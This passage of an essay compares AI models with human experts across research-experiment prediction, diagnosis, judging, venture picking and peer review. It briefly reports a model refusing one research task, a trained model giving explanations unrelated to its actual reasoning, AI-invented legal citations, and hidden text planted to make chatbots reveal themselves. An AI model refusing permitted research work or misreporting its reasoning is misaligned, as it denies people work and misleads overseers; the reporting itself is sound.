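Much of this knowledge can also be put into words, which counts against the view that intuition cannot be. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 solve new questions and collect general rules that led to correct answers. According to one rule, a network makes no progress on certain classification tasks until its weights have moved far from their starting values, so in short training runs the recipe with the largest stable steps tends to do best. When given 20 such rules, GPT-4o improved from 53.2 to 67.6 per cent on 50 questions. Claude Opus 5 did not improve, presumably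 because it already knew most of them.

A simple formula, a weighted sum of 87 features of the question, got 74.2 per cent right after being fitted to questions of the same kind. That is well above the best researcher and close to the best models, which were not fitted to such questions. A model's win over experts is less impressive here because, as in Meehl's comparisons, a simple formula can beat them too.

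### Predicting results on real tasks

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used eight past data-science competitions instead of artificial data. The tasks included spotting toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes to a working program, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the score after each change.

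Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82 per cent of the time. It was worse at predicting by how much. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, always running its top-ranked idea would yield about 70 per cent (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes.

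Reasoning helped here, unlike on *ArchitectureIQ*. The R² of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, and two other strong models gained about as much. The two weakest models gained nothing. Reasoning may have helped the strong models here because a real program gives them more to work out, such as whether a change fits the existing code. Bansal and colleagues found that the three strongest models did worse when they saw the idea without the code, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

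Performance was uneven in the way Kahneman and Klein describe for professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. The study did not test any people, so it can't show whether an experienced engineer would have predicted better.

### Designing experiments against human experts

Researchers seldom choose from a ready-made list of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can decide what to try, learn from the result and decide what to try next. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers, but they published one task that they did not use in the test.

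In that task, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin to 12 million in Zulu. The researcher must select 500 million tokens to train a small language model on. The score measures how well the model predicts good-quality text, with each language weighted equally. A natural first experiment is to give every language the same share of the tokens, repeating the Zulu and Basque text when it runs out.

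To separate taste from programming skill, the person or model being tested only describes experiments. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for everyone, without knowing whether a person or a model is in charge. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours overall. The final score is based on test data the participant never sees.

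The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience in the area of their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

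### How the compute multiplier works

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach score *s* ÷ model's GPU hours to reach score *s*

Here *s* is the lower of the two final scores, and whoever finished with that score is treated as taking all 40 hours to reach it. If the model finishes higher and passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes lower, at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

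Each model made six attempts per task. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another gets a multiplier of 1. Comparing a model with the expert gives little information when the model is far weaker or far stronger, so they measured the oldest models against GPT-4 and the newest against Claude Opus 5.0, then used models of intermediate strength to convert the results to the human scale.

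A second measure uses only the final score, regardless of speed. On its scale, a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's result gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
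| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its result. The comparison is fairly demanding, because a model's average attempt has to beat the best of at least two experts. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

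The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. The final result has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved much more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at going beyond it.

### What the models do differently

The strongest experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. People proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, and the leading models about 24. The models did well despite being worse at telling real improvements from random variation, but that weakness could hurt their results more in fields with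 noisier measurements.

The models' ideas were mostly combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none whose main component was new. It found none among the human submissions either. Of those, 20 per cent followed existing recipes, 72 per cent combined published parts and 8 per cent modified a published part. With forty hours on one processor, combining known methods well may work better than inventing new ones.

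All the tasks also provide a clear score, which real research often lacks. In a variant of four tasks, the participants did not know how the score worked and had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. No experts attempted this variant, and their performance might have fallen as much. The problems were also chosen in advance, so the results do not cover the part of research taste involved in choosing what to work on.

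Little of this success resembles intuition. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of about 0.6 at its lowest reasoning setting and about 1.3 at its highest. When a scaffold forced it to keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop. Experts also do some of this deliberately, but the comparison cannot show whose first hunches were better.

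In a separate test that comes closer to measuring hunches, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. The models could see each experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Error is measured in units of the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time.

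The best models' error is about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211. It has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and if that trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030. Prediction has improved far more slowly than the compute multiplier, which suggests that the models' recent gains came mostly from something other than better prediction, such as better planning or wider reading. No people took this prediction test.

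### Ranking one's own ideas

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom by having them propose the experiments they judged. In October 2026, six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Before any experiments ran, the models estimated each one's chance of passing a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI then attempted all 415 experiments, so the study also shows what the models would have missed by pursuing only their top-ranked ones.

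Three AI auditors judged the results, and two of the same models also searched the literature for earlier work. They rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, four models working alone and in teams all wrote down the same experiment first, a check of the paper's argument that its method was correct.

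The models' first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because always choosing the experiment they had written first would have done about as well. The models chose that experiment in 47 per cent of cases. The experiments they wrote first were also the most obvious. Of these, 61 per cent appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35 per cent of those they wrote last.

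The models' probability estimates had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always predicting the usual success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five written plans, did about as well. The hours of reading and searching that produced the experiments gave no measurable advantage in predicting their results.

The Kanke study had no human baseline, and AI models made every judgement of quality. Human researchers may also rank their ideas in the order they thought of them, which would fit Klein's finding that experts usually start with the most typical option. The study does show that a model can propose many worthwhile experiments without being much good at telling which is best.

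### Good taste or conformity?

In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues compared models with whole research communities. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

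Citation overlap is the number of works that a proposal and a paper both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 20 works and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 30, or one third. The score depends on the closest match for each proposal and for each paper. For ideas, an AI judge compared summaries on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Points on which papers seldom agree counted for more.

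The human level is how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. They still fell short when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers. They came closer to the human level on which problems to study than on how to solve them.

Part of the gap may come from timing, because a paper from August 2026 could be a response to work from that spring, while the agents had no information from after 2025 except what some of the models had learned in training. Most of the six models were also small or cheap, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

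Even a perfect score would not show whether the agents had good taste or had only predicted what would be popular. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that matching measures agreement with what a community chose to do and does not by itself show quality. On such a test, the astronomers of 1633 in Felin and Holweg's example would have scored well by agreeing that the sun went round the Earth.

One of their examples shows the difficulty. Some large language models are divided into many specialised parts and use only a few at a time, so loading the right parts can slow them down. A 2026 paper proposed retraining the model to reuse the parts it had recently used. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need, so that they could be loaded early. The comparison counted this as a different approach but did not show that it was worse.

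To measure quality separately, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 model proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the model that best matched human ideas, got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the worst at matching, got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Human papers that matched no proposal scored almost the same as those that matched one. Matching human ideas was therefore a poor guide to reviewers' ratings.

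The reviews give some independent evidence that the AI proposals were weaker than the papers. The proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71, and proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest. Two things probably exaggerate this difference. The reviewers thought that 86 per cent of the proposals were AI-written, so the test was only partly blind. Researchers also usually publish after running their experiments and dropping many of the ideas that failed. A fairer test would compare the AI proposals with untested human proposals.

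### What training on results adds

Researchers seldom get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, because a project can take months and people rarely find out what would have happened with the idea they rejected. But a model can learn from the results of thousands of projects at once.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) tested models on 11,488 pairs of rival ideas, drawn from published rankings of methods for language tasks, with the names and results removed. The model reads the goal and both ideas, and predicts which did better. It sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

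An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 20.1 per cent before training and 77.1 per cent after. GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, scored 61.1 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. The training and test sets shared no ideas, but they drew on the same rankings and years, so the trained model could have learned which kinds of method tended to win there.

The version that scored 77.1 per cent answered directly. Versions trained to reason first, with rewards for correct answers, scored about 69 to 73 per cent. One of these learned to skip the reasoning and still got the answers right. Another sometimes produced the explanation that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Like many human experts, these models could make good judgements without being able to explain them accurately.

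The advantage over GPT-5 nearly vanished on newer rankings from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules. The directly trained model scored 45.7 per cent on these and GPT-5 scored 46.0, while the best of the versions that learned to reason reached 49.1. On another team's set of questions, that same version scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 51.4 for GPT-4.1 with a search tool. Some of what the models learned in training was therefore general, but much of it was specific to the field. Mule and colleagues did not test human researchers on any of these sets.

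A model can also use feedback without further training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 the records of earlier experiments and asked it to predict the effects of new ones. They scored how well it ranked the new experiments, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no better than chance. Across five research settings, the records raised its average score from 0.506 to 0.774. In one setting, increasing reasoning from low to maximum raised the score only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding the records at low reasoning raised it to 0.892.

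In the same setting, Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, and the weakest model with records of experiments did better than the strongest without them. This makes it less surprising that ten solved examples helped so little on *ArchitectureIQ*, where each question used a new dataset. The records described up to several hundred experiments on the same system, which is much closer to the repeated experience a nurse gets on a ward.

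Records from other systems helped less, raising the average ranking score from 0.63 to 0.73 in a test on five language models. They can also lead to wrong predictions. A simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments wrongly predicted that a new version of an optimizer would improve a model called Nanochat. Similar changes had usually improved other models, but Nanochat already used a good optimizer of that type, and the change made it worse. Claude Opus 5, given no records, predicted almost exactly how much worse it would get.

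## How do models compare with doctors, lawyers and investors?

Machine-learning researchers can check predictions about an experiment by running it. Other professionals seldom get such a clear answer. A doctor may eventually learn what was wrong with a patient, but no later event shows whether a judge decided a case well. Studies comparing models with these professionals have used whatever standards were available, from confirmed diagnoses to the opinions of colleagues. Most have also let the model write out an analysis before answering, so they are better evidence of how models compare at careful work than at snap judgement.

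### How much should a new finding change a diagnosis?

The script concordance test comes closest of any medical test to measuring clinical intuition. Medical educators developed it to assess reasoning under uncertainty. The "script" is the mental outline of a disease that doctors build up from seeing many patients. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds new information. The test-taker rates how the new information affects the suggestion, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

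Suppose a woman has sudden chest pain and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then notices that one of her calves is swollen. Clots often form in the leg and travel to the lung, so the doctor should suspect a lung clot more strongly, but it is not obvious how much more.

In principle, probability theory gives the answer. The odds of the diagnosis after the finding are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more common the finding is in people who have the disease than in people who don't. If the chance of a clot was 20 per cent and a swollen calf is three times as common in people with one, the chance rises to about 43 per cent. But doctors rarely have a reliable figure for the patient in front of them, so examiners put the question to a panel of experienced doctors instead. The usual scoring is

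credit = panellists who gave that answer ÷ panellists who gave the most popular answer

The test measures agreement with experts because it scores each answer by how many panellists chose it. If 12 of 20 panellists choose +1, six choose +2 and two choose 0, then +1 earns a full point, +2 half a point and 0 a sixth of a point.

McCoy and colleagues turned this into a test for language models, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Its 750 questions come from ten datasets covering several countries and specialities, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark built on emergency-room cases, reports that the four leading models tested consistently did worse than expert clinicians. Models often scored below even senior residents, who are still in specialist training, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*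 attributes this to overconfidence.

In the example of the swollen calf, a model that answered +2 would get only half a point, even though its answer was in the right direction. A model can therefore score low by exaggerating the evidence as well as by misreading it. According to the magazine ICT&health, McCoy concluded that models also give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their judgments when information about the patient changes. Some of the training meant to make models more helpful had made their overconfidence worse.

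Written reasoning did not obviously help. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint of the study, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

The two models rank in the opposite order on other medical tests. Extra reasoning steps may therefore help little in judging how strongly one cue counts, but this is only a hint because the models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

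Those models are now old. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* of 21 models, including GPT-5, according to TechTarget. HealthDay (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate when they gave a final diagnosis but did worse at the differential, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* adds that this weakness appears when information is scarce, which is when a doctor relies most on experience.

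Rao and colleagues' overall score penalizes uneven accuracy. It plots a model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a five-sided figure and uses the figure's area as the score. A model with 0.9 in four domains and 0.3 in the fifth would average 0.78, but its area would be only about 0.59 of the maximum. The score also compares models with the correct answers, not with doctors, who may find an early differential diagnosis just as hard.

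### Models and physicians on the same cases

The strongest recent comparison with physicians, however, favors the model. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* on April 30, 2026, tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that o1 consistently did better than physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases.

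One set of cases came from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor works through a puzzling case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. In 143 of these cases, o1's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3 per cent of the time and put it first 52 per cent of the time. The list included either the correct diagnosis or a near miss 97.9 per cent of the time.

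Google researchers got a similar result with their medical model AMIE on more than 300 conference cases. According to NEJM Journal Watch, AMIE received only the history of the patient's illness, while board-certified clinicians also had the test results. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses still included the correct one more often than unassisted clinicians' lists did.

A confirmed diagnosis is a better standard than a panel's opinion, so these results are better evidence of accuracy than the script concordance scores. However, the journal publishes the conference cases, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Hospital records are much less likely to be in the training data, so the emergency cases are the more convincing part of the *Science* study.

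The findings are compatible if models are better at naming a disease than at judging how much one new fact should change its likelihood. Someone can reach the right diagnosis from a full case description and still give too much weight to a swollen calf. The formats also differ, because a script concordance question requires one number, while a conference case gives a reasoning model plenty of text to work through. O1's success is therefore evidence about long analysis. The model also started from a written case, after somebody had examined the patient and decided what to record.

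### Judges who depart from the law

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they apply the law strictly, and realists if fairness or sympathy also influences them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested which kind of judge GPT-4o would be by repeating an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. Its versions differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and how well the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The human judges had shown the opposite pattern.

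In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, to repeat a second experiment, first run on 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard.

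A judge applying a rule decides by a fact specified in advance, while a judge applying a standard weighs several facts. For example, when an accident involves two American states, a court has to choose which state's law to apply. The traditional rule is to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Many courts now follow a standard instead and use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

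GPT-5 followed the law in every case. The judges followed it 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random between two possible rulings. With only 61 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their figure runs from about 40 to 65 per cent.

The judges were not necessarily wrong. People who write a rule have typical cases in mind and cannot foresee every other case. A ban on vehicles in a park is presumably not meant to stop an ambulance on its way to a patient, and a good judge sees this without being told. If some of the judges' departures from the law were of this kind, getting a perfect score for compliance means deciding some cases differently from a wise judge.

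The details of the experiment make this defence less persuasive. Skilled judges should depart from the law more often under a standard, which leaves them more room, than under a rule. In a passage that a reader quoted on Hacker News, Posner and Saran report a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant, and the judges made errors even under a rule. The same reader points out that the rulings concerned technical matters of jurisdiction, not fairness. Judges have less reason to make exceptions in such matters than in sentencing, for example.

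One could test the defence by comparing judges who saw the same version of the case. If most of them departed from the law, they may have recognised something the rule missed. If they split evenly, about half were wrong, whatever the right answer was.

The result shows that the model can reliably apply law to the facts of a written case. This is deliberate analysis rather than a first impression, and it is only part of a lawyer's work. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes that courts are receiving more and more filings with legal citations that AI invented.

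### Law professors marking each other's answers

A student's question about contracts often has no single correct answer, because a good answer has to weigh competing arguments. So for their paper *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (May 27, 2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford and his co-authors asked law professors which answers they preferred.

Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask, and short answers to them. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro and its NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its user supplies, answered the same questions. The professors then compared answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that they chose the AI answer over a colleague's 75 per cent of the time.

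A preference of three to one is large, but it comes from a small number of professors and questions. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* reports 2,918 comparisons, all made by the same 16 professors about the same 40 questions. If those professors share a taste for a certain kind of answer, the large number of comparisons will not correct for that bias.

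Readers may also prefer an answer because it is fuller or better organised, but it is harder to explain the professors' judgements of harm this way. They marked 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning, but only 3.5 per cent of the AI answers, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. Fluent writing could hide some errors, but it would have to hide many to explain a gap that large.

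The study is good evidence that a model from 2025 could write better short explanations of contract law than a typical professor, but it does not measure whether students learned more. Professors are also used to explaining in person, where they can see from a student's face or next question what the student has misunderstood.

### Picking successful ventures

Investors' judgements can eventually be checked against outcomes, and Csaszar and colleagues chose a setting where the outcome is known within weeks. On Kickstarter, people try to raise money from the public to make a product before a deadline. The team chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, each with a goal of at least $10,000, and collected all predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025. The projects had launched after the models' training ended, and the team registered the predictions before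 the results were known.

Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words. GPT-5 wrote these from the campaign pages, leaving out the product's name, the amount raised so far and the backers' comments. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote an analysis and then predicted which project would raise more. The number of wins determined a project's place in that model's ranking.

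The human participants were 346 managers and three investors. The managers, recruited online, each compared three pairs of projects, and the team combined their choices into one ranking. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the team hid text in the project descriptions instructing language models to use certain words. The investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

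The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the real one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is how many places a project's predicted rank was off, and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect order gives a correlation of 1, and a random one gives about 0. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical miss of about six places, 0.45 to about nine, and 0.04 to about twelve.

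| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 19 models, and the top score among many usually owes something to luck. But most of the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the models' strong performance does not depend on one lucky score. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The team also tested the models on 26 more projects. Their correlations were slightly lower, and broadly the same models did well.

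The last column of the table mostly reflects whether a forecaster picked two particular products. It divides the money raised by a forecaster's five highest-ranked projects by the money raised by the real top five. Two projects, a device for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, together raised 78 per cent of the top five's money, so anyone who ranked both in their first five scored at least 78 per cent. The managers did about as well as the leading models on this measure, and much better than any investor.

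### Why human forecasts made the model worse

Combining forecasts often improves them, because one forecaster's errors cancel another's. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, though, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A formula for averaging two rankings with equal weight shows roughly why:

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*c*)

In this formula, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two forecasters' correlations with the results, and *c* is the correlation between their forecasts. The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at between about 0.2 and 0.58. With *r*₁ = 0.74, *r*₂ = 0.45 and *c* = 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which matches what the team measured. If *c* had been 0.2, the formula would have given 0.77, and adding the investor would have improved on the model's 0.74.

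So the investor was less accurate than the model, and their rankings were not different enough for the investor's to correct the model's mistakes. Giving the model more weight would have reduced the accuracy lost by averaging the two, but in these results the investor's ranking added almost no information to the model's. Combining two strong models, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, raised the correlation to 0.77, though the gain could be due to chance. Csaszar and colleagues warn companies against having people make the final choice when a model is already clearly better at the task. They did not test having people and models discuss a forecast while making it, which might work better than averaging.

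### Were these people experts?

The managers had management experience and said they had evaluated business alternatives, but nothing suggests they knew crowdfunding. The three investors were current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital, investment banking and consulting. That experience is relevant, but it is not the long practice with quick feedback on the same task that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition. Kickstarter could provide such practice, since projects close every day, and people who run campaigns for a living may well have it.

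The projects' published results suggest that even a little of that knowledge would have helped. Thirteen of the 30 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most were all physical products. Someone who always picked a physical product over software, and chose at random between two of the same kind, would have ordered about 69 per cent of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, but a regular Kickstarter backer might have known it beforehand. Gemini's 79 per cent is clearly better than the rule, which is more impressive than beating the investors.

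The written summaries may also have favoured the models. They left out the photographs and videos that backers use to judge a product, and the investors could not meet the founders as they normally would. Csaszar and colleagues accept that this task suits inference from patterns better than a task such as predicting whether a new business model will succeed in a young industry. They also note that strategy has no equivalent of the world chess champion, whom everyone would accept as the benchmark for a machine.

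Every model wrote an analysis before choosing, so the study does not isolate the models' first impressions. Comparisons between related models are inconclusive about whether reasoning helps. A version of Grok 4 with reasoning did far better than the one without, but DeepSeek's ordinary chat model did better than its reasoning model.

### Reviewing research papers

Peer reviewers draw on much of what they know about their field to judge whether the argument in a colleague's unpublished paper holds up. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared such reviews with AI reviews in a 2026 working paper. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays experts well to review papers before their authors submit them to a journal. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* quotes him as saying they had expected to find a good justification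 for human reviewing. Any bias from his position should therefore have favoured the human reviewers.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) covers 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026. The team had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers at its highest reasoning setting. In one version, the model received the instructions that rapidPeer gives its reviewers and had no tools. In another, it had a specially written prompt and searched the web about 12 times per review. Both versions involved long analysis, and the second also relied on a scaffold.

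Most of the judging was done by another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which saw each pair of reviews in both orders.

It preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten of the pairs without knowing which review was which, and preferred the AI review in 87 per cent of their 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims, relative to their number, as the human ones.

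In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave objects that the judges did not see the papers under review, so they could tell which review read better but not whether its criticisms were right. He adds that models tend to prefer text written by AI, and that the team did not test whether the judges' choices were based on style or content. King and Worthington partly answered these objections with a later check, reported by Dolan. They also gave GPT-5.5 the full paper, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This does not rule out a bias toward AI prose. The editors' verdicts are not subject to that bias, but they cover only ten papers.

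Other comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. Dolan cites a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal scored reviews on seven criteria, and the human reviewers did worse than Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of them.

Planted errors are a firmer standard than preference, because the researchers know what is wrong with the paper. In 2008 a team put methodological mistakes into three reports of clinical trials and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 27 per cent of the mistakes on average. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues have now given the same task to 15 language models. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 per cent and that even the weakest model found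 more than half. The models might have read about the 2008 experiment in training, but the best result was 99 per cent in a further test based on 58 trials published in 2026.

This is evidence against the claim that models can produce ideas but not assess them, at least for errors of method. But the comparison with people is uneven. Nobody had told the reviewers in 2008 to list every mistake, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. Some of today's standards for clinical trials also did not exist in 2008.

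A reviewer who stops at a fatal flaw has also judged which problem matters. Musgrave considers this judgement the best part of human reviewing and thinks a rubric that rewards thoroughness undervalues it. Editors could test the skill directly by asking experts and models to name the most serious problem in a paper, then checking the answers against papers whose central claim later failed.

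## What makes a comparison between models and experts fair?

In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the professional forecasters clearly outscored the bots individually, but the two teams almost tied, so the result depends on whether one compares individuals or teams. Many disputes over whether models match experts are mainly about choices like this one, which researchers usually make before anyone answers a question.

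### Who stands for human skill

Patients choosing between a chatbot and whichever doctor is on duty need to know how the model compares with an ordinary doctor, more than how it compares with the country's best diagnostician. But if a company claims that its model exceeds human ability, the fair comparison is with the best individuals, or with a team of experts who can discuss the case. On *ArchitectureIQ*, a test of how neural networks train, the average researcher scored 51 per cent, the best researcher 66 and the leading models about 76. The gap between the average and best researchers was 15 points, wider than the gap of about 10 between the best researcher and the models.

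Some expert baselines represent neither ordinary professionals nor the best ones. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) tested how well models reply to awkward messages in real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Its "human expert" was a single graduate student with a background in psychology, who answered all 312 conversations and scored higher than any model. With only one person, we can't tell whether another expert would also have beaten the models, and a background in psychology doesn't guarantee skill at answering sarcasm.

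People can also hold models to too high a standard. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. He complains that researchers examine a machine's performance sceptically but seldom examine the human performance they compare it with. Felin and Holweg come close to anthropofabulation when they contrast language models with Galileo and the Wright brothers.

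Baselines age as well, as in the dispute over whether superforecasts from 2024 are a fair opponent for the AI systems of 2026.

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance. In their 2022 paper *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues had already called for more rigour in comparing people with machine-learning systems.

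Better reporting would at least let readers judge a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, what qualified them, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's, and if they have no human baseline, explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences. Because the reports came out a few months before the standard, they show developers' existing habits rather than their willingness to comply.

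### Small samples and lucky winners

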